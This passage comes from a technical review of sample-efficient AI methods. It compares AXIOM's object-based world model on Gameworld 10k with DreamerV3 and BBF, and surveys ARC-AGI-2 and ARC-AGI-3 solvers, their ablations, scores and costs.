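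This lets AXIOM learn from one event, but it also fills the recurrent model with near-duplicate clusters. So every 500 frames, AXIOM tests up to 2,000 pairs of the model's clusters. It merges a pair if the resulting simpler model explains rewards and motions at least as well, on a measure that penalises complexity. Heins and colleagues call this Bayesian model reduction.

### A ball and a paddle

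In a game like Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The slot model would find a small white object and a wide blue one, and the identity model would give them different types. If the ball is at height 11 and falling 3 units per frame, and AXIOM already has a motion for this, it will correctly predict heights of 8 and then 5.

The ball touches the paddle at height 5. AXIOM predicts that the ball will be at height 2 in the next frame, but it is at 8. No motion in the library fits, so the transition model adds one that reverses the ball's vertical velocity. The recurrent model adds a cluster that links this motion to a ball touching a paddle, and from then on AXIOM can predict a bounce.

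Later the ball gets past the paddle and AXIOM loses a point. After this happens at several places along the bottom edge, AXIOM can merge the separate clusters into one rule, which also covers places where the ball has never landed.

To choose its next move, AXIOM imagines 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long. Some repeat choices that looked good a moment ago, and others are random. It gives each sequence the score

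Σ_{t=0…31} γ^t · ( r_t + λ · g_t )

where r_t is the predicted reward at step t and g_t is the information gain, meaning how much AXIOM would learn about interactions. The discount γ is 0.99 and the weight λ is 0.1. If staying still leads to a missed ball and moving left leads to a bounce and a broken brick, moving left gets the higher score. AXIOM makes only the first move of the best sequence, looks at the new frame, and plans again.

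This way of planning comes from active inference, a theory that treats seeking reward and reducing uncertainty as parts of one goal. AXIOM's designers included the value of information in the score, whereas the Adaptive Agent learned when to explore by training on billions of practice tasks.

### The comparison on Gameworld 10k

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they created with help from a language model. Several resemble classics such as Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They compared AXIOM with two general deep-learning agents, DreamerV3 and BBF. DreamerV3 trains a neural network as a world model and learns to act using simulated experience from it, while BBF learns which actions bring reward without modelling the game. Every agent learned each game separately in 10,000 steps. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, and its last two columns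 show AXIOM with one part switched off.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
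| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had the best average score of the three agents on six games and tied for the best on two. Its lead was largest on Gold and Hunt, where the others hardly learned anything. It scored below both rivals on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it was better or on par in every game. On Drive, it trailed BBF by more than the usual variation between runs.

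Merging was essential on Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions and has to apply what it learned in one place elsewhere. Information gain lowered the average score on eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. It draws AXIOM towards events it has learned little about, and in these games many of those are collisions that lose points.

In Cross, the player has to get across a busy road. AXIOM without information gain earned the table's best score on the game, −7, by giving up after a few collisions. A higher score on Cross therefore doesn't necessarily mean better play, which also makes DreamerV3's win there hard to interpret.

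In another variant, the researchers set by hand the distance at which objects interact, instead of having AXIOM learn it. This raised the average score on nine of the ten games, and the variant beat both rivals on all ten. But the researchers had to tune the distance for particular games, so the improvement is the kind of short-term gain from human knowledge that Sutton describes.

### Size, time and more data

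AXIOM is far smaller than competing agents, but it isn't the fastest. The totals below are the measured time per step multiplied by 10,000.

| Agent | Adjustable values | Time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3–1.6 million | 270–552 ms | 45–92 minutes |
| BBF | 6.5 million | 135 ms | 23 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 1,044 ms | 2.9 hours |

Heins and colleagues report about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF, which doesn't fit their measurements for AXIOM. Learning from a frame takes AXIOM only 18 ms, and planning takes up the rest. The lower figure is for 64 imagined sequences instead of 512, which made no significant difference to the scores. AXIOM won most games when given equal data, but it used more computing time than BBF.

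The researchers also gave the rivals 100,000 steps on two games. On Hunt, BBF reached the level AXIOM had reached after 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress. On Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM. Without AXIOM's built-in structure, BBF therefore needed up to ten times as much data to match it on Hunt, and both rivals would apparently need even more on Gold. This is good evidence of a better offset but little evidence about the exponent, because the games stayed equally simple and the researchers didn't report longer runs of AXIOM.

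In another test, the researchers changed the colours or shapes of all the objects halfway through. AXIOM coped well with new shapes. New colours often made it treat familiar objects as new types, so its score dropped and then recovered. They could prevent this in some games by making AXIOM ignore colour, which would be much harder to do in a neural network. Ignoring colour didn't help in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape. Neither change affected BBF, perhaps because it had learned so little by then.

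### What the games favour

VERSES's own introduction to the agent, *AXIOM*, lists the rules behind the games, which closely match the agent's design. Objects are shapes of a single colour, which suits a slot model that gives each object one typical colour. They move in a series of straight lines, like the motions in the transition model. At most one interaction happens per frame, and only at short range, so considering the nearest object is usually enough. Points arrive in the same step as the event that caused them, so AXIOM never has to work out which earlier event earned a reward.

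VERSES acknowledges this, writing that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment". In an earlier post, it had originally set a more ambitious goal of human-level play on real Atari games after 12 minutes. The company later objected that Atari games have distracting quirks, such as a ball that periodically disappears in Pong and a penalty in Kaboom that arrives long after the player misses the bombs.

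Removing such quirks is reasonable in an experiment on whether built-in objects speed up learning. But a flexible agent has to handle games that weren't designed around its assumptions, and people can play Pong despite its disappearing ball. *Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually test object-based world models on basic shapes and linear motion, so AXIOM's simplified games aren't unusual.

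AXIOM started each game with built-in assumptions about objects, while BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn everything from the game itself. A network pretrained on other games with moving objects would have been a more informative baseline.

### Other games in 2026

No published study seems to have tested AXIOM on games outside Gameworld. Soothsayer Analytics (2025), an outside firm, compared it with DreamerV3 in a validation study that VERSES published, but that study also used the Gameworld games. VERSES (2026) announced in June 2026 that it was discontinuing its AI operations. Companies do this for many reasons, so it isn't evidence against the method, but it makes a larger test less likely.

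Related work suggests that building in objects can also help neural-network agents in more complicated games. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, added information about objects to a learned world model called STORM. Their system, OC-STORM, clearly outperformed plain STORM on Atari games with a limited number of steps. It also learned boss fights in Hollow Knight, a visually complex game, from less experience than earlier methods needed. Unlike AXIOM, it gets its object features from a vision network that other researchers had trained, so it combines an assumption about objects with the products of scaling.

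A general network without built-in objects can also learn quickly if it has first been trained on other games. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a transformer with 35 million weights on recordings of people playing some ARC-AGI-3 games. They then showed it recordings of different games, and it updated its weights after every step. They counted how many times each of 69 rules had to apply before the transformer could predict its effects with an average accuracy of 70%.

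The transformer reached this level for half of the rules within 36 occurrences and for 62% within 100. That was more than twice the share for any other system tested, including DreamerV3's world model, which was pre-trained on the same games and, like the transformer, updated its weights after every step. A frozen copy of the transformer learned few of the rules. The experiment shows that a system can beat DreamerV3 with little data without having objects built in. It can't show whether this approach is better than AXIOM's, because Onoda and colleagues didn't test AXIOM.

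### The Recursive Cortical Network

An older system gives some idea of what can happen to such an approach in the long run. In 2013 the company Vicarious announced that it could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs. According to Live Science, critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would accept this. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues published one in *Science* in 2017, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, which presented the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN).

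Like AXIOM, RCN has assumptions about objects built into its design. According to Vicarious, RCN treats an object's outline separately from its surface, and the object separately from the background. It represents a letter's shape explicitly, at several levels. When letters overlap, it works out which letters are present and, at the same time, which parts of the picture belong to each. Dileep George of Vicarious compared this built-in structure to a "scaffold" that evolution had created over millions of years.

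RCN broke text CAPTCHAs, and it beat deep networks on a test of reading text in natural scenes while using 300 times less training data. Science Friday reported a larger reduction, of about 5,000 times. George and colleagues, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2017), point out that one deep-learning system had needed millions of labelled examples for a single style of CAPTCHA.

Vicarious saw CAPTCHAs as a way to demonstrate a general method for computer vision, but RCN never became a standard method. The company turned to robotics, and Intrinsic, an Alphabet robotics company, bought it in 2022. TechTalks (2020) wrote that a deep-learning system might learn to recognise objects, separate them or reason about hidden parts, but not do all of these. A leading general model can now do all three and also read distorted text, with no special design for letters.

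These models learned from vastly more data than RCN, so their results don't refute the claim that RCN is data-efficient. Data efficiency mattered less for CAPTCHAs because developers can collect or generate almost unlimited pictures of text. An unfamiliar game has no such supply of data, so AXIOM's efficiency matters more there.

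## ARC-AGI-2: small networks, symbolic search and language models on the same puzzles

The ARC puzzles are good for comparing systems with very different amounts of built-in structure and earlier training, because each puzzle gives only two or three examples of its rule. Researchers have tried small networks trained only on puzzles, a program with no neural network, and language models trained on much of the internet.

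### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

A score on ARC-AGI-2 means little unless we know which puzzles it refers to. Developers and ARC Prize test systems on three sets of 120 puzzles each:

- The *public evaluation* set, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists puzzle by puzzle, is online together with its answers.
- The *semi-private* set is unpublished, but Chollet and colleagues warn that it could leak, because ARC Prize has to send it to companies' servers to test their models.
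- The *private* set is fully hidden and decides the final results of the yearly competition.

The competition runs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. While teams are still submitting entries, Kaggle shows a "public leaderboard". Despite its name, this leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private puzzles.

Small differences in score don't mean much either. On a set of 120 puzzles, each one is worth 0.8 points, and a system that solves 13% of such puzzles in the long run could easily score from 7% to 19%.

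Vakde considers language models' scores on the public set useless, since the models train on web pages that contain the answers. Scores on that set are more reliable for a network that starts from random weights and trains on a known list of puzzles, though its designers can still tune it until it does well on the set.

### HRM and the value of a second attempt

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence presented in 2025, has 27 million weights and was never trained on text. One part of the network does quick, detailed calculations, and another part updates more slowly and guides the first. HRM trained only on ARC data and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a figure cited in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025). Systems based on large language models had reached 87.5%, but with far more training.

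HRM's designers credited its two-speed structure, which they compared to the brain. ARC Prize tested this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which appeared on ARC Prize's *Blog* in August 2025. On semi-private puzzles, HRM solved 32% of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

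- An ordinary transformer of about the same size came within roughly 5 points of the two-speed network.
- Letting the network revise its answer once, instead of not at all, added 13 points.
- Training on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles alone, without any other puzzles, gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full training.
- HRM's designers had made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, by rotating the grids or swapping colours, for example. About 300 copies worked just as well.

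So HRM gained little from the part inspired by the brain and a lot from a rather ordinary part that its designers had hardly discussed. Without the ablation, its score would have looked like strong evidence for hierarchical reasoning. This is a good reason to be careful with any system that combines a theory of intelligence with several engineering improvements.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the revision and dropped most of the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single network with 7 million weights. It works with three things: the question x, its current answer y, and a set of numbers z that serves as scratch paper. Chollet and colleagues describe the loop, which looks like this:

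```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        z ← network(x, y, z)
    y ← network(y, z)
```

The inner loop updates the scratch paper using the question and the latest answer. The last line then uses the scratch paper to write a better answer. In a puzzle where coloured cells fall, for instance, the first answer might put one cell in the right place and leave another in mid-air. The next round starts from this answer, so it only has to fix the second cell.

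During training, the system compares its answer with the correct grid after every round, not just the last, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it is given. It uses the same weights in every round, so a very small network can carry out a long calculation.

TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Vakde objects that the figure of 7 million weights is misleading, because TRM also learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every puzzle and altered copy it trains on. Vakde estimates that these embeddings add more than 100 million weights. Both figures are accurate, since only 7 million weights are used on every puzzle, but the larger one matters for judging how much the system could have memorised.

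### A transformer for 67 cents

Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia 5090. The model, which uses no recursion, solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, about the same as TRM. Renting the card for both training and answering all the puzzles cost 67 cents.

*New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, an earlier post by Vakde, explains that when the network answers a puzzle, it receives only the new input grid and the embedding for that puzzle, not the demonstration pairs. Any information about the rule therefore has to be in the network's weights or in the embedding, put there by gradient descent on the demonstration pairs.

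Vakde also removed or changed single parts, with these results on the same public puzzles:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44% |
| Training to predict the input grids as well as the outputs | about 40% |
| Positions with one coordinate instead of three | 24% |
| No embedding for each puzzle | 24% |
| Separate training for each puzzle | 20% |

A transformer normally receives a grid as one long row of cells, numbered from first to last. In a grid ten cells wide, cell 14 is directly below cell 4, but the network has to learn this. Adding more coordinates provides the information directly, and this change alone accounts for 20 points.

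Vakde thinks researchers shouldn't build inductive biases into models and calls such techniques "anti-bitter lesson tricks". Yet the coordinates build in knowledge about grids, much as convolution builds in knowledge about pictures. So do the rotated and recoloured copies, which Vakde admits to using and wants to get rid of. Even at this small scale, a researcher who tries hard to follow Sutton's advice still relies on human knowledge to make good use of about a thousand puzzles.

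The result weakens the case for recursion. Vakde argues that recursion's only confirmed benefit is letting a network do more computation without moving more data through memory. This goes a bit too far, because ARC Prize found that revision clearly helped HRM when everything else stayed the same. Vakde's transformer reaches 44% without revising its answers, but it differs from HRM and TRM in many other ways, so its score doesn't show that revision is useless. Adding TRM's loop to Vakde's transformer would be a fairer test.

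Vakde expects a transformer of this kind to reach 65% with few changes. Several runs of the model together solved 55% of the puzzles. But a solver has only two attempts per puzzle, so Vakde would need a way to recognise which run had the right answer.

On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach scored 7%. Both TRM and Vakde's transformer lost more than four fifths of their score on the newer puzzles, which usually combine several rules. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles. Training on the concepts evidently isn't enough when a puzzle combines them in a new way. The transformers trained on invented grammars also did poorly on new combinations.

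Small networks have improved since then. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition, which uses semi-private puzzles. That is more than four times TRM's score on ARC-AGI-2, though on a different set of puzzles. "From scratch" means only that the weights started out random. The network could still have trained on any number of puzzles, including new ones made by people or programs, so the result can't be compared with Vakde's as if both had used the same amount of data.

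### Is training on the test puzzles meta-learning?

Some researchers accused Vakde of training on the test. Vakde replied convincingly that the network never trained on the hidden outputs, and that solvers are meant to learn from the demonstration pairs, as people taking the test do.

It's less clear that the network has learned how to learn. Write e_k for the embedding of puzzle k. Training looks for the weights θ and the embeddings that minimise

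sum over puzzles k, and over the known pairs (x, y) of puzzle k, of error( f_θ(x, e_k), y )

This formula trains the network to fit all the known pairs at once, including those of the puzzles it will be tested on. Unlike the outer loop of GPICL or MLC, it doesn't reward the network for learning quickly from a few examples, so multi-task learning combined with test-time training is a more accurate description.

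The finished network therefore can't attempt a puzzle that arrives after training, because it has no embedding for it. It would have to train again, whereas GPICL and MLC can start on a new task immediately. Vakde concedes that it is valid to criticize the method for training on all the test puzzles together instead of one at a time.

The network carries something over from one puzzle to another, since its score falls from 44% to 20% when it trains on each puzzle separately. HRM's 10-point loss when ARC Prize removed the other puzzles also suggests this, but it is weaker evidence because HRM could still use what it learned from one evaluation puzzle on another. The network could be carrying over concepts such as symmetry or counting. To test whether it also carries over a better way of learning, one could freeze the weights, give it an unfamiliar puzzle, and see whether it can find a suitable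 embedding from three example pairs.

Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, uses no transfer from other puzzles. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. With only 76,000 weights and about 20 minutes on a graphics card, it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC looks for the shortest program that would print the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The program can print anything in the answer's place, but the shortest one that reproduces the known grids usually fills it by applying the puzzle's rule. Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC instead trains a network, penalizing both its mistakes and the amount of information it stores.

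It does have another kind of knowledge. Its designers made the network equivariant to swapping a puzzle's colours and turning its grids. Their knowledge that these differences don't matter partly makes up for the training puzzles the network never sees.

### AlexNot: a solver without a neural network

Case and Danger took the idea of compression further by leaving out the network. Their 2026 program, AlexNot, writes candidate rules as explicit code and looks for the one that compresses the examples best. Its three parts correspond to the three claims in the title of their paper.

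The first part scores each candidate. A good rule should be short and should make few mistakes, so the score adds up complexity and error. If both are measured in bits, the total is

length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

The three example outputs in the falling-cells puzzle from the start of this report have 27 cells in total. Correcting one cell takes about 8 bits: 4.8 to identify the cell and 3.3 to specify one of ten colours. The program lengths below are invented.

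| Candidate rule | Program | Wrong cells | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid as it is | 2 bits | 6 | 48 bits | 50 bits |
| Flip the grid upside down | 5 bits | 3 | 24 bits | 29 bits |
| List every coloured cell in the outputs | 40 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| Let coloured cells fall until something stops them | 15 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 15 bits |

The list contains no mistakes, but it is long and can't be applied to a new grid. Flipping is a simpler rule than falling and gets two of the three examples completely right, but adding the corrections for the third makes it longer than falling overall.

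Scores like these can also be read as probabilities, because each extra bit halves a rule's probability. The falling rule is 14 bits shorter than the flipping rule, so it is about 16,000 times as probable. AlexNot keeps a range of candidates weighted in this way, so it is another case of hypothesis-based perception. Unlike Monty's hypotheses, its candidates are programs that can express a rule nobody stored in advance.

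The second part is an evolutionary search, which starts with a population of candidate programs, keeps those with better scores, varies them, and repeats. This helps because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 50 basic operations, there are 2,500 two-step programs but 312 million five-step programs, so a search that tries them all gets only about two steps further with several thousand times the computation. An evolutionary search can do better if a partly right program scores higher than a completely wrong one, as flipping does in the table. It can still get stuck if none of the steps helps on its own.

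The third part is a set of hand-written pattern-matchers, which suggest where to search. They contain the core knowledge that the puzzles assume, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same. For example, if the input and output contain the same coloured cells in different places, a pattern-matcher might suggest a rule about movement. The search can then skip rules that change colours.

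Sutton would object mostly to this last part, because the pattern-matchers contain people's ideas about grids, and a puzzle that needs some other idea may be out of reach. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, for instance, describes a solver with objects and a specially designed programming language built in. The solver scored 13.5% on the training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.5% on the evaluation puzzles. Compression and search are general methods, and Case and Danger used them in a second program, AlexNot-ODE, which rediscovered known equations from physics, biology and business in sparse, noisy data.

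AlexNot did much better than that on harder puzzles, solving 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, or 16 puzzles. It used 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. Its score is also higher than the ARC-AGI-2 figures for TRM, CompressARC and Vakde's transformer, but only by about six to eleven puzzles.

The low price is impressive, but it excludes the work of writing the pattern-matchers. It is also only one point on a scaling curve. At this price, Case and Danger could let AlexNot search thousands of times longer and still spend less than the neural-network solvers in the competition cost.

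### Combining AlexNot with NVARC

Case and Danger combined their program with NVARC, which had won the 2025 competition. Two researchers at the chip company Nvidia built NVARC around a language model with 4 billion weights that, according to Nvidia, outperformed far larger and more expensive models. They trained the model on many synthetic puzzles that they generated. For each test puzzle, NVARC then uses test-time training on the demonstration pairs. According to ARC Prize (2025), parts based on TRM also contributed to the final system. NVARC solved 24.03% of the private puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

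NVARC comes closer to meta-learning than Vakde's transformer does. Training a model on many complete puzzles teaches it to use the demonstration pairs in its input, a skill it can then apply to new puzzles. But the synthetic puzzles again come from people's ideas about what a puzzle might contain.

Together, AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that a combination of neural and symbolic methods is better than either alone. The arithmetic fits this reasonably well. If the two systems always solved the same puzzles, the combination would stay at 24%, and if they never did, it would reach 37%. If solving a puzzle with one made no difference to the chance of solving it with the other, the expected score would be

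1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 34%

The actual score is close to this, which suggests that the explicit search finds rules the network misses. But the three figures come from different sets of puzzles, so we can't tell exactly how many points AlexNot added. Improving a system that already solves nine puzzles out of ten would also be much harder for AlexNot. Case and Danger call the program a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

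### The 2026 competition

Faisal reports that a year after NVARC's win, four teams solved more than 85% of the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and won the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that this score comes from the hidden part of the test. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize thought that the main obstacle to such accuracy was engineering, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas.

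These systems have to run offline, so they can't use a larger model over the internet. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit for competition entries of $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Chen therefore scored 67 points higher than NVARC at no more than about twice NVARC's cost per puzzle. All the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can analyze them part by part, as ARC Prize did with HRM.

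The $50 limit excludes the cost of training a system's components, which have become much stronger. NVARC used a model with 4 billion weights, while Frieder's agents, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, run a compressed version of one with 176 billion. A score of 90% on limited hardware is impressively efficient, but it doesn't show that a clever method can replace large-scale training, because teams can now use models that have already been trained at that scale.

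### Scores and prices of commercial models

Commercial models face no such limit on hardware. The table shows some recent scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's page on that model identifies the 90.4% as a semi-private score, so the others are presumably semi-private too.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
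| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, newer version | October | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | November | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | October | 22.7% | 1.9% |

The top three models are only two or three puzzles apart, so their order means little. Nemotron, at the bottom of the table, scored below TRM's published results on both versions, even though TRM has only 7 million active weights and has never trained on text, so general training on text doesn't automatically make a model good at these puzzles.

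Most people would probably score lower than the leading models. ARC Prize's 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 combines many people's answers. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that about 53% would be a fairer comparison. The 98% figure for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score.

Prices have also changed quickly. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 per puzzle. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private results of a successor from 2026 at three levels of effort:

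| Effort | ARC-AGI-2 score | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.22% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 71.67% | $2.39 |
| High | 72.08% | $2.74 |

Switching to the newer model improved results far more than giving the older one more computation. At roughly the same price, the newer model solved nearly twice as many puzzles. More computation for answering helped at first, but going from medium to high effort added less than half a point, a levelling off that ARC Prize describes as typical of reasoning models.

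These prices leave out the cost of training, which Vakde considers unfair to small networks. The 67 cents for Vakde's transformer is its entire lifetime cost, while a company can spend an enormous amount training a language model before it answers any puzzles. But users don't buy the language model only to solve puzzles, so charging its whole training bill to ARC would be equally unfair.

### Search with a better guesser

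The more successful systems still use explicit search. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a method much like AlexNot's, in which programs evolve over several rounds, except that a language model writes and revises them. Imbue reports that this made cheap models two to three times as good. Its best results were 34% with an open-weight model and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

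AlexNot and Imbue both search for programs that explain the examples, and differ mainly in how they generate programs to try. AlexNot uses hand-written pattern-matchers and scores 13%. Imbue uses a language model, and scores 34% with an open model and 95% with a stronger commercial one. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the systems use very different amounts of computation and the language models may have trained on similar puzzles. Still, the results suggest that explicit hypotheses are useful and that a large trained model is much better at generating them than hand-written rules.

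Newer models have also matched the gains that search gave older ones. Imbue's 34% was a record for open models in February 2026. By August, ARC Prize listed Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, at 42.4% without Imbue's method. ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build this kind of refinement into their own systems.

Vakde doubts that these gains reflect better general reasoning. Language models that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and models without special training in reasoning still score in single digits. Vakde concludes that companies have been teaching their models to solve ARC puzzles, probably by training them on many synthetic ones.

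This is probably partly true, and ARC Prize suspects something similar. But the newer puzzles are also harder for people. If the comparable human score really fell from 98% to about 53%, some of the models' initial drop came from the puzzles' difficulty and not from a lack of familiar material. Vakde also accepts that the leading models can now learn nearly anything given enough training data, which is a large part of what Sutton predicted. The disagreement is over how much data they need, so Vakde would like ARC Prize to ban synthetic puzzles on the first two versions and rank systems by how well they learn from the thousand or so puzzles that people made.

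## ARC-AGI-3: explicit hypotheses against stronger models

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start, but in the games of ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find out the rules by acting, and unnecessary actions lower its score. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading language models scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026. Six months later, one scored 99.9%. In between, several teams built harnesses that made language models write down hypotheses and test them, and scores rose sharply. It's unclear how much these harnesses still matter now that the models are stronger.

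### The games and their score

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. A level ends when the player meets a hidden condition, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Random play sometimes completes the first level.

The designers assume the same core knowledge as in the puzzles and rule out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also want every game to be new. They consider two games probably too similar if one program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

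The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. Most of the experiments with harnesses used only the public games.

The score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, h, and compares it with the agent's number, a:

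level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game's score is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100%. Here is an invented game with three levels:

| Level | Human median | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
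| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The agent scores (1.15 + 1.28 + 0.75) / 6, or 53%, although it completed every level. If it had needed only 30 actions on level 3, it would have scored about 90%.

Most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48%. This is plausible because someone who needs 40% more actions than the median on every level scores only 51%.

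The score counts only actions in the game. An agent can think for hours, or try thousands of moves in its own simulation, without losing points. This rewards any harness that can replace game actions with computation.

### How Schema turns a game into a program

Schema has a language model write the game down as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, define the program P by its inputs and outputs:

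(predicted next screen, new memory) = P(memory, screen, action)

The program needs a memory because the screen may not show everything that matters, such as which fuel stations the player has already used. The model decides for itself when to do each of the following:

1. It writes code that picks out objects on the screen and specifies what each action does to them.
2. The harness replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
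3. The harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a goal the model has chosen. This costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and drops the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

In one level of the game LS20, for example, the player carries a coloured key. The program predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness stopped the plan, and a replay showed that the program accounted for 138 of the 139 recorded actions. The model then added a rule that a certain marker changes the key's colour, and the new program accounted for all 139. A search through 795 states found a 15-step route to the next level.

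Unlike Monty, which scores thousands of hypotheses side by side, Schema mostly repairs a single program.

Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested each version with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people needed the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
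| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

The check during a plan is the simplest of these parts, and removing it did the most damage. In another level of LS20, the agent assumed that it could refuel at the same station twice. Without the check, it continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. Without planning, the model worked out its route by hand in one level and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system, even though its program had passed all 252 checks.

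### OPINE-World and the choice of what to try

A program can explain everything the player has seen and still be useless if the player hasn't seen enough. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built a harness that keeps track of what the agent has yet to find out. It assumes more than Schema does, because it always divides the screen into objects and sorts them into types. For each type of object, action and surroundings, it counts the effects it has seen. It can then calculate

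uncertainty = 1 − s / (n + 1)

where n is the number of observations and s is how many of them showed the most common effect. A combination that the agent has never tried has an uncertainty of 1.

Suppose the player has pressed "right" ten times, moving six times and staying put the other four. The uncertainty is 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. The games contain no chance, so a mixed result means that the hypothesis is incomplete. If the model proposes that walls block the player, the harness can divide the ten cases into six with open space on the right and four with a wall. The uncertainties are now 1 − 6/7 = 0.14 and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20, and they will approach zero with more cases. The agent can then turn to objects with higher uncertainty. OPINE-World also uses a Bayesian version of this calculation to rank what the agent should try next.

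Like Schema, it writes a program, checks it against past screens and uses it to plan. It also keeps notes in ordinary language for ideas too uncertain to program. In a colour-matching game called ft09, it can note that grey may be a neutral colour without building that assumption into the program.

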